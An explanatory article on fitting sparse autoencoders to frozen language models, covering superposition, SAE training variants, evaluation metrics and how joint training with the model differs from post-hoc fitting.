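# Fitting a Sparse Autoencoder to a Frozen Language Model: How It Separates Interpretation from Training, and What the Autoencoder Adds of Its Own

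## Background: activations, superposition and the idea of a lens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, picked from a large set the SAE has learned. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, to find out what information a model holds at some point in its computation. They usually fit the SAE to a frozen model, a trained model whose weights stay fixed while they study it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the method this way. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts.

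### What a transformer computes

The language models discussed here are transformers, networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A transformer's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve these predictions. A pretrained model has already been trained this way on a large body of text, and its weights then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew each time it runs. In work on SAEs, an activation is the vector (list of numbers) that the model computes at one point inside it for one token.

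In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist describes a large version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a matrix turns each incoming token into a vector of 1,600 numbers. The vector passes through 48 blocks, each of which returns a vector of the same size. The transpose of the same matrix turns the last vector into 50,257 scores, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

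*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token's vector separately through a row of units called neurons. Each layer computes a result F(x) from the stream x and adds it back, so the stream becomes x + F(x). At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

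Many neurons have to share each dimension of the stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The stream also has no preferred axes. If you rotated the whole stream and made the matching change to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the seventh number in the vector to mean anything.

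### From neurons to superposition

Neurons inside an MLP layer look more promising, and some of them track a single recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and an observer learns little from seeing one active. For several years most researchers in the field thought polysemantic neurons were the norm in language models, but some of them disputed this in 2026.

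The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed using very small networks. Under this hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a clause describing music or a token referring to Martin Luther King. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. Sharing dimensions this way helps only if most features are absent most of the time.

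An example with three features and two dimensions shows why. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. The network stores a feature by adding its direction to the activation. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

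| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activation | Strengths read back for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. If each feature occurs on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, then about 99 percent of the tokens with any feature have exactly one, so the overlap causes very little error. If each occurred on half of all tokens, tokens with more than one feature would outnumber tokens with exactly one.

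Elhage and colleagues found that training alone produces such arrangements. They trained a network to compress artificial features through a narrower layer and reconstruct them at the output. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were absent. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle above. These arrangements require the ReLU at the output, because a purely linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

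Real models have far more than two dimensions in which to represent features. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Even so, a network may not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later theoretical treatment of the same toy model, describes a partial regime in which directions already overlap but the network still leaves some features out. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far findings from the toy model carry over to large networks. Superposition in language models began as a hypothesis, well demonstrated in a toy model, and most SAE research started from it.

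*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes polysemanticity, a property of a single neuron, from superposition, a property of a whole layer. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token with certainty when the neuron is on and divides its probability evenly among the other three tokens when it is off. The average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always divides its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7.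 Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to build readable models by forcing activations to be so sparse that superposition could not occur, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that this approach could not work for language models and turned to decomposing models after training.

### Sparse coding, from vision to language models

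Decomposing an activation means recovering the features that went into it, and the answer isn't unique even when the feature directions are known. The three directions of the triangle sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three changes nothing. The activation (0.5, 0.87) is A and B at strength 1 each, but it is also A and B at strength 2 with C at strength 1. Choosing between such sums requires an extra assumption, and the natural one is that few features are present at once. If negative strengths are ruled out, the sum with the fewest terms is A and B at strength 1, which is the right answer.

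Sparse coding assumes that a vector can be written as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and it learns the set from data. The method comes from vision research. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that any natural image needs only "a small number of descriptors out of a large set". They wrote each patch of an image as a weighted sum of basic patterns. They learned the patterns by minimising the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that rose as the weights spread over more patterns.

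They first tested the method on artificial images built from known components, which it recovered. They then trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the patterns were small, localised and oriented, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. The cost function had no term for edges or orientation. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), by the same two researchers, covers the case needed for superposition, where there are more patterns than input dimensions.

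To apply this to a neural network, a researcher replaces image patches with activations. Yun and colleagues did so for the layers of a transformer in 2021, but the present line of work goes back to *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), a preliminary report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at the company Conjecture. They generated artificial activations from known directions, using twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its own input) with a penalty on the activity of its hidden units. The autoencoder found the true directions, which slightly surprised them because they had thought it might reconstruct the data well and still miss them. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* later reproduced this result. On a small language model, the results looked different enough from those on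 artificial data that they asked for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

Two papers applied the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their learned directions scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than the model's own axes, random directions and older statistical decompositions, although the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from their 512-neuron layer, learned sets of 512 to 131,072 directions, and examined one set of 4,096 in detail. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and Gao and colleagues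 also scaled it up. By October 2026 Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) had surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

### Reading a model without changing it

An SAE on a frozen model is a post-hoc tool because researchers fit it after the model's training has ended, so it has no effect on that training. It is also a lens, an auxiliary model that they fit to another model's activations to read them. Post-hoc tools and lenses both existed before SAEs.

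Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a simple classifier, or probe, to each layer of an image network and trained it to predict the image's label from that layer's activations. They likened the probes to thermometers, and could take readings while the network was still training because they blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into it. In the pretrained network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block. But in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random weights also cut the probes' error, from 8 to 2 percent. A probe's low error therefore does not by itself show that the network learned what the probe predicts.

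The word "lens" comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 post. The logit lens takes the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its last vector into token scores, and applies it to the vectors of earlier layers. For a passage containing "model with 175", the top-scoring token at intermediate layers is "million", and by the final layers it is a comma. Nostalgebraist chose the name because the technique is one way of extracting information, and shows only "some of what is going on, not all of it".

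The logit lens can also mislead. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that on two other models it often returned the input token in more than half the layers (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned linear map and a constant for each layer of a frozen model. They trained these to match the model's final prediction, because training them on the true next token would have rewarded the lens for learning things that the model had not.

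SAEs are less constrained than any of these methods. A probe needs a label chosen in advance, and the logit and tuned lenses can express an activation only as a prediction of the next token. An SAE has neither restriction, but somebody has to name the directions it produces afterwards. It also has many more weights. For a stream of 1,600 dimensions, the map of a tuned lens has about 2.6 million weights per layer, while an SAE with eight times as many directions as dimensions has about 41 million.

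A feature is a property that the model itself represents, whereas a latent is one unit in the SAE's hidden layer, with its direction. The full set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction in their notation. They treat activations as sums of unknown network features g and aim to learn, for every g, a dictionary direction f with f ≈ g. Researchers can check this on artificial data, where they chose the features themselves, but nobody has a list of a language model's features to check against. Much of the literature still calls latents "features", which assumes that the two match. Bricken and colleagues also use the word that way, but they left open whether models consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

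Freezing the model ensures that the activations come from the model in use and that nobody has altered them to get a readable result. It does not guarantee that an SAE has recovered the structure in those activations, or that the model uses what the SAE has found. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat these as separate claims that need different evidence. Anyone interpreting an SAE result therefore has to ask how much of it comes from the model and how much the autoencoder has added.

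## How the autoencoder is fitted, step by step

Researchers fit an SAE in two stages. They first run text through the frozen model and record its activations. Then, without running the model again, they train the SAE to reproduce those activations using only a few latents at a time.

### Recording the activations

Fitting starts with choosing a model, a place inside it to record activations, and the text to run through it. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) fitted more than 400 SAEs to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google DeepMind. They recorded activations at three places in a block: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream after the MLP layer. An SAE on an attention or MLP output describes what that one layer contributes, while an SAE on the residual stream describes the running total of contributions up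 to that point. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. They expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. The text usually resembles the model's pretraining data.

The model processes the text in fixed-length passages, and the researchers save one vector per token. Lieberum and colleagues discard the vectors for special tokens that mark padding or the start or end of a text. The SAE receives only vectors, not the tokens themselves.

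The next step is to shuffle the vectors. Vectors from the same passage tend to resemble each other, and without shuffling, a training step that uses 4,096 vectors (a common number) would take them from only eight passages of 512 tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives this as the reason for drawing vectors from a shuffled buffer. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled theirs in buckets of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but did not check.

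The last step before training is to put the vectors on a standard scale. Their lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and the squared error differs by even more, so a sparsity penalty that suits one layer would be far too weak or too strong for another. Lieberum and colleagues divided all the vectors from one place by a single number, chosen so that their mean squared length was 1, and built that number into the SAE's weights after training. Gao and colleagues instead centered each vector by subtracting the average of its components, then scaled it to length 1. Their method discards the differences in length between tokens, so the SAE does not have to reproduce them.

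### Encoding, decoding and updating

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x with n dimensions and a dictionary of m latents, it computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. The dot product of that row with x, plus the latent's entry in the bias b_enc, gives a number called the pre-activation. The activation function f turns most of the pre-activations into zeros, and the resulting vector z is the code. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, d_i. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength z_i, plus a constant vector b_dec.

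Many SAEs subtract b_dec from x before encoding. This doesn't change what the finished SAE can compute, because W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc equals W_enc x plus the constant b_enc − W_enc b_dec.

Classical sparse coding searches for the best code separately for every vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, note that this does not scale to modern language models. An SAE's encoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a simple function. This is much faster, but the resulting code may not be the best one the dictionary allows.

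The loss for one activation is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The original choice for S is the L1 norm, the sum of the strengths.

Training changes the SAE's weights in whatever direction lowers this loss. Writing e for the error x − x̂, and η for the step size, the simplest form of gradient descent makes these changes for every active latent under an L1 penalty:

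- its direction d_i moves by 2η z_i e, towards the part of the activation that is still missing;
- its encoder bias changes by η(2 d_i·e − λ), and its encoder row by the same amount times x.

The encoder raises a latent's strength if the missing part's component along the latent's direction is greater than λ/2, and otherwise lowers it. In practice, researchers average these changes over a batch of activations and use an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

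The gradient of the loss stops at the activation x. Because x depends on the language model's weights, the chain rule could in principle carry the gradient back into the model, but post-hoc fitting doesn't compute that part. The training program treats x as a constant, both as the encoder's input and as the reconstruction target. Often the model is not even loaded, because SAEs typically train on cached activations with no gradients available, as Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) point out in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. Fitting changes only W_enc, b_enc, W_dec, b_dec and any thresholds inside f.

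One variant, the end-to-end SAE, uses the model during training. Training inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model and penalises the SAE for changing the model's output. The gradient passes back through the model's later layers to reach the SAE, but the weights of those layers do not change.

Most SAEs start with random directions of length 1 and with W_enc set to the transpose of W_dec, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. Training then updates the two matrices separately. Lieberum and colleagues also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps. After every step, they rescaled each direction to length 1.

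An L1 penalty requires this rescaling or something equivalent. Without it, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Alternatively, the penalty can multiply each strength by the length of its direction. Halving the strengths and doubling the lengths then leaves the penalty unchanged, so the lengths don't have to be held constant.

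### One activation under four activation functions

A small example shows what the choice of f does. The activation is x = (2, 3), and the dictionary has four directions of length 1:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1), d_3 = (−0.8, 0.6), d_4 = (−0.6, −0.8)

The encoder's rows equal these directions and both biases start at zero, so the pre-activations are the dot products of x with each of the four directions: 2, 3, 0.2 and −3.6. The vector x equals 2d_1 + 3d_2. The third pre-activation is slightly positive only because d_3 partly overlaps with d_2.

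| Activation function | Code z | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 3, 0.2, 0) | (1.84, 3.12) | 0.04 |
| ReLU, encoder biases lowered to −0.2 | (1.8, 2.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 2.8) | 0.08 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds at 0.5 | (2, 3, 0, 0) | (2, 3) | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2, 3, 0, 0) | (2, 3) | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 3) | 4 |

**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** ReLU sets the negative pre-activation to zero but keeps the spurious 0.2, so three latents are active and the remaining error is (0.16, −0.12). With λ = 0.4, the update rule above lowers all three biases in the proportions 0.08, 0.64 and 0.8, so the spurious third latent falls fastest. If the biases reach −0.2, that latent is off, but the other two strengths are each 0.2 too low and the remaining error is (0.2, 0.2).

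Training does not correct this shortfall, because the exact code has a higher loss. The loss is 0.08 + 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.92 at the code (1.8, 2.8, 0, 0) and 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2 at the exact code (2, 3, 0, 0). For a single latent with correct strength s and fitted strength z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. The L1 penalty therefore makes the strength too low by the same amount however strong the latent is, an effect known as shrinkage. It happens because the penalty grows with the strength, although the aim was only to penalize strengths for being above zero.

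Counting the active latents directly, with the L0 norm, would avoid this. But the count does not change when a strength changes slightly, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot minimize it. The L1 norm is a substitute with a useful gradient.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs by keeping the dictionary and the choice of active latents fixed and searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These strengths were higher on average than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but neither higher nor lower on average in TopK SAEs. The search noticeably improved reconstruction for both kinds, so even without shrinkage an encoder does not assign the best strengths to the latents it selects.

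**JumpReLU** sets a pre-activation to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This removes the spurious 0.2 without lowering the other two strengths. Each latent has its own threshold θ_i, learned during training. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) applied JumpReLU to SAEs, with an L0 penalty in place of L1.

The thresholds have the same problem as the L0 count: moving one slightly usually changes nothing for a given activation. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold turns the latent off on the few tokens where its pre-activation was just above the old one. Each of those tokens saves λ in penalty and loses whatever the latent was contributing to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the derivative of the average loss is

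(average of 2θ_i d_i·e on tokens exactly at the threshold − λ) × p_i(θ_i)

where p_i(θ_i) is the density of tokens at the threshold. Training raises the threshold when the latent is worth less than λ there, and lowers it when the latent is worth more. Since almost no token sits exactly at the threshold, they estimated the derivative from pre-activations within a narrow window around it, 0.001 wide on normalised data. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier and a wider one makes it more biased. The penalty acts only on the thresholds, and all the other weights train purely to reconstruct.

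With **TopK**, f keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Because this fixes the number of active latents, the loss is just the squared error, and researchers have no λ to tune. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents. With k = 2, the autoencoder reconstructs the example exactly, but with k = 1 it loses the entire first component.

**BatchTopK.** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit of k active latents as an average across a batch instead of to each activation. For a batch of n activations, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations. Suppose k = 1 and the batch contains x = (2, 3) and a second activation, (0.3, 0.1), whose pre-activations are 0.3, 0.1, −0.18 and −0.26. TopK keeps the 3 from the first activation and the 0.3 from the second, for a total squared error of 4.01. BatchTopK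 keeps the 3 and the 2, both from the first activation. It reconstructs the first activation exactly and the second as zero, which reduces the total squared error to 0.10 with the same number of active latents.

In a trained BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found some tokens with one active latent and others with more than 80. After training, they replaced the batch rule with a single threshold, which they set by taking the smallest strength that survived in each batch and averaging it over many batches. Otherwise, a token's code would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

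Some rows of the table have no error because two directions at right angles can reproduce any activation in two dimensions. A real SAE uses far fewer active latents than the activation has dimensions, so some error almost always remains. Besides affecting this arithmetic, the four functions reflect different assumptions about how a model's features are distributed.

### Dead latents

If a latent is inactive on a token, its strength is zero and the reconstruction loss does not update it. A latent that is inactive on every token therefore stays inactive, and researchers call it dead. Barez and colleagues list several causes: a starting direction that few activations come near, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and competition from latents that already cover the common patterns.

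Dead latents are most common in large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found up to 90 percent dead latents without countermeasures, and they cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. These figures depend on how researchers define a dead latent. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens, while Barez and colleagues suggest an activation rate below 0.01 percent as a possible cut-off. A latent that is active once in 100,000 tokens would be dead only by the second definition.

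Bricken and colleagues periodically restarted dead latents, using activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents in two other ways. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added an auxiliary loss. To compute this loss, the program uses the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error e left by the normal reconstruction. It then adds the squared error of this second reconstruction to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This gives the dead latents a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the live latents missed. The auxiliary loss added about 10 percent to the training compute, and in an SAE with 16 million latents only 7 percent were dead.

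The auxiliary loss does not always prevent dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, the number of dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs rose when only about 15 latents were active at a time, even with the auxiliary loss. Most of these latents were still active occasionally, but rarely enough to count as dead.

### From a latent to a label

Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and for tens of thousands of latents they leave this to a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a standard version of the procedure:

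1. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly.
2. They gave the passages to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for a short description of what they had in common, such as "sentiment terms".
3. They assembled 100 test passages, of which 50 activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 were random passages that did not.
4. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received the description and predicted, for each test passage, whether it would activate the latent.

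The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1. It measures how well a description predicts when a latent is active, but does not test what the model does with the corresponding direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish such descriptions from output-oriented ones, which predict what a latent contributes to the text the model generates.

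The score has a weakness even as a test of when the latent is active. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to a description that covered every use of "stop". The description covered the cases where the feature was active (good recall) but also many where it was not (poor precision).

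A test with random negative passages can fail to show that a description is too broad. If the 50 activating passages all contain "don't stop" and only one of the 50 random passages contains "stop", the description "the word stop" classifies 99 of the 100 passages correctly. If all 50 negative passages contained "stop" in other phrases, it would classify only 50 correctly, no better than guessing. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a description as a hypothesis to be tested on both new positive examples and hard negatives like these. Gao and colleagues expected overly broad descriptions to become a more serious problem as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

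They also tried a kind of description that takes less computation and makes precision easier to measure. A program takes a passage that activates the latent and cuts words from the beginning for as long as the latent stays active. It then checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace without turning the latent off. This produces short word patterns with gaps, which a computer can match against any amount of text. Such patterns can describe a phrase like "don't stop" but not most abstract topics.

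### Measuring the fit

**L0** is the average number of latents active per token. The squared error usually falls as L0 rises, so comparisons between SAEs are of little use unless their L0 values are similar. TopK and BatchTopK let researchers set L0 directly. With ReLU and JumpReLU, they have to train SAEs with several values of λ and measure the resulting L0.

**Explained variance** compares the SAE's squared error with that of a constant guess, the average activation x̄:

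explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always returning the average. In the batch of two activations above, the average is (1.15, 1.55), and always returning it gives a total squared error of 5.65. TopK's error of 4.01 gives an explained variance of 0.29, and BatchTopK's error of 0.10 gives 0.98. Both have an L0 of 1. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus the explained variance.

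Training aims for high explained variance at a low L0, but achieving this isn't enough to show that the dictionary is meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an SAE with unlimited latents, one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but its dictionary would contain no information about the model.

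**Splicing** tests whether the reconstruction preserves the information the later layers use. The model runs as usual up to the chosen place, where a program replaces x with x̂, and the later layers continue from x̂. The model's weights don't change.

**The loss gap** is the resulting rise in the model's next-token loss:

loss gap = loss with the reconstruction spliced in − original loss

This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If splicing raises the loss by 0.1, the geometric mean of those probabilities falls by about 10 percent. Some researchers also compare the full set of output probabilities with and without splicing, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical.

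SAEs with similar explained variance can have different loss gaps. In Gemma Scope, explained variance was roughly comparable at all three places in a block, but the loss gap was consistently larger for the residual stream than for attention and MLP outputs. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because all information from earlier layers has to pass through the stream, while the output of any one layer is usually only a small part of it, so a large error in that output does less damage.

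Older papers often report the loss recovered, which scores the spliced model's loss on a scale from 0 (the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros) to 1 (the original model's loss). Even a very poor reconstruction can score highly, as Gao and colleagues point out, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly.

### A real configuration

Korznikov and colleagues describe a typical SAE for research on a small model. They recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Each activation has 2,304 dimensions, and each dictionary has 32 times as many latents (73,728), so the two matrices of one SAE together contain about 340 million weights.

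The training text was 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in passages of 512 tokens. Training used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and 4,098 activations per step, for about 122,000 steps. ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK versions were trained at five target values of L0 from 80 to 320. At an L0 of 160, about 0.2 percent of the latents are active on an average token. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single Nvidia A100 processor.

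About 0.1 percent of the latents in the fully trained SAEs were dead, meaning they activated less than once per million tokens. The researchers labelled and scored a random sample of 200 live latents from each SAE at an L0 of 160. To check what the usual scores measure, they also trained versions in which the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. They call these versions "frozen" because part of the SAE stayed fixed. Gemma's own weights were fixed in every version.

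## What freezing the model separates, and what changes when the model is trained too

Researchers who stop the autoencoder's gradient at the activation train the language model first, then the autoencoder. If they let the gradient continue into the language model, they would train both together and end up with a different language model.

### Two problems in sequence, or one sum

Write θ for the language model's weights and φ for the SAE's. The next-token loss L_LM(θ) depends only on the model. The SAE's loss L_SAE(θ, φ) depends on both, because the model computes the activations that the SAE has to reconstruct. Post-hoc fitting solves

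θ* = the θ that minimises L_LM(θ)

φ* = the φ that minimises L_SAE(θ*, φ)

Joint training minimises one sum, in which a number β sets how much the SAE's loss counts:

(θ′, φ′) = the pair that minimises L_LM(θ) + β L_SAE(θ, φ)

In post-hoc fitting, φ does not appear in the line that determines θ*, so fitting the SAE cannot change the model. Even if the SAE is bad, the model behaves as it did before the fitting. Researchers can discard the SAE, refit it with a larger dictionary, or compare it with another SAE on the same activations. The model's predictions change only while the SAE is spliced into it.

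Joint training gives none of these guarantees. Suppose that training always finds the true minimum. No weights have a lower next-token loss than θ*, so L_LM(θ′) ≥ L_LM(θ*). No pair has a lower sum of the two losses than the jointly trained pair (θ′, φ′), so L_SAE(θ′, φ′) ≤ L_SAE(θ*, φ*). Joint training therefore can't improve the model's next-token loss or worsen the SAE's loss. Real training stops short of the minimum, so experiments can come out differently, but a lower SAE loss after joint training is still expected whether or not the model has become easier to understand.

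The activation x = (2, 3) from the earlier example shows one way this can happen. A TopK SAE with one active latent reconstructs it as (0, 3), with a squared error of 4. In post-hoc fitting that error remains, so a researcher can see that the SAE has missed something. In joint training the gradient also reaches x. The derivative of the squared error with respect to x is (4, 0), so a step of size 0.1 moves the activation to (1.6, 3) and cuts the error to 2.56. Further steps shrink the first component and the error towards zero, because the model stops representing what the SAE could not reconstruct. If the component helps prediction, the next-token loss counteracts this shrinkage, and β determines which effect is stronger.

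### Lowering the loss without making anything easier to read

The SAE's loss can also fall without any meaningful change to the model. Transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it, often with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared component and so removes any overall scale. A model could therefore lower the SAE's loss by halving everything it adds to the stream, including the original token vectors. Its predictions would stay the same as long as the matrix that produces the token scores did not change.

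| | Original | Everything halved |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 3) | (1, 1.5) |
| What the next layer reads after RMSNorm | (0.78, 1.18) | (0.78, 1.18) |
| Reconstruction with one active latent | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) |
| Squared error | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths (L1) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Active latents | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error divided by squared length | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Halving the model's activations cuts the squared error to a quarter and the L1 penalty to half, but the same latent is active on the same token and the reconstruction misses the same share of the activation. Halving them again would cut the error to a sixteenth of its original value. If the model is frozen, the scale of its activations can't change this way during fitting. Researchers often rescale a frozen model's activations beforehand, but that only changes the units.

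Dividing the error by the activation's squared length removes the reward for shrinking activations, but the model could still lower this ratio in other ways without the SAE's reconstruction improving. For example, LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of a vector's components, so a model could add 100 to every component without affecting any later layer. The SAE could reproduce the addition with its constant b_dec. The squared error would stay the same while the activations grew longer, so the ratio would fall.

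### Training the model and the SAE together

Chen and colleagues (2025) knew of only two attempts to train a language model and SAEs together, both on toy models. In one of these, described in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, Lai and Heimersheim (2024) trained a small, four-layer GPT-2 with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They placed an SAE before the first block and after each block, aimed for an L0 of about 10, and added the SAEs' losses to the next-token loss. To stop the activations from shrinking, they scaled the reconstruction loss down by the activations' magnitude.

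After training, they discarded these SAEs and fitted new ones, at a range of L0 values, to both the jointly trained models and ordinary models of the same design. They averaged the results over ten pairs of models. At the same L0, the new SAEs usually had a smaller loss gap on the jointly trained models. The third layer was the least consistent, with SAEs that were usually better but sometimes worse. Splicing in the SAEs at every layer at once also degraded the jointly trained models less than the ordinary ones.

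The jointly trained models reached a slightly lower next-token loss than the ordinary ones after the same number of steps, which seems to violate the inequality above. Lai and Heimersheim plausibly suggest that the ordinary models overfitted because the data set was so small, and that the extra loss may have reduced overfitting in the jointly trained ones. They don't know whether joint training would still lower the next-token loss on a large data set. Giving the SAEs' losses too much weight made the model's predictions worse.

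The title of Lai and Heimersheim's post overstates what their experiment measured. They acknowledge assuming that better SAE results mean a more interpretable model, and describe how this assumption could fail. For instance, if two features often occur together, the model could write one shared direction whenever either is present. L0 would fall and the loss gap could too, but the latent for that direction would represent both features. They saw no sign of this when they worked with the latents, though they report no systematic test.

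A reader of the post asked why the original SAEs were discarded, and whether an SAE that had "co-evolved with the model" was likely to seem more interpretable than it was. Lai replied that the original SAEs were quite good. The new ones were fitted to show that joint training had changed the model's own weights, and they do show that. They only partly answer the reader's worry, because they rest on the same assumption as the old ones, that each activation is a sum of a few directions. Weights that training has adjusted to suit one set of SAEs will tend to suit another set of the same kind. The new SAEs were fitted to a frozen model, with all the guarantees that brings, but joint training had already altered that model. The experiment does not show that an ordinary model has the same features.

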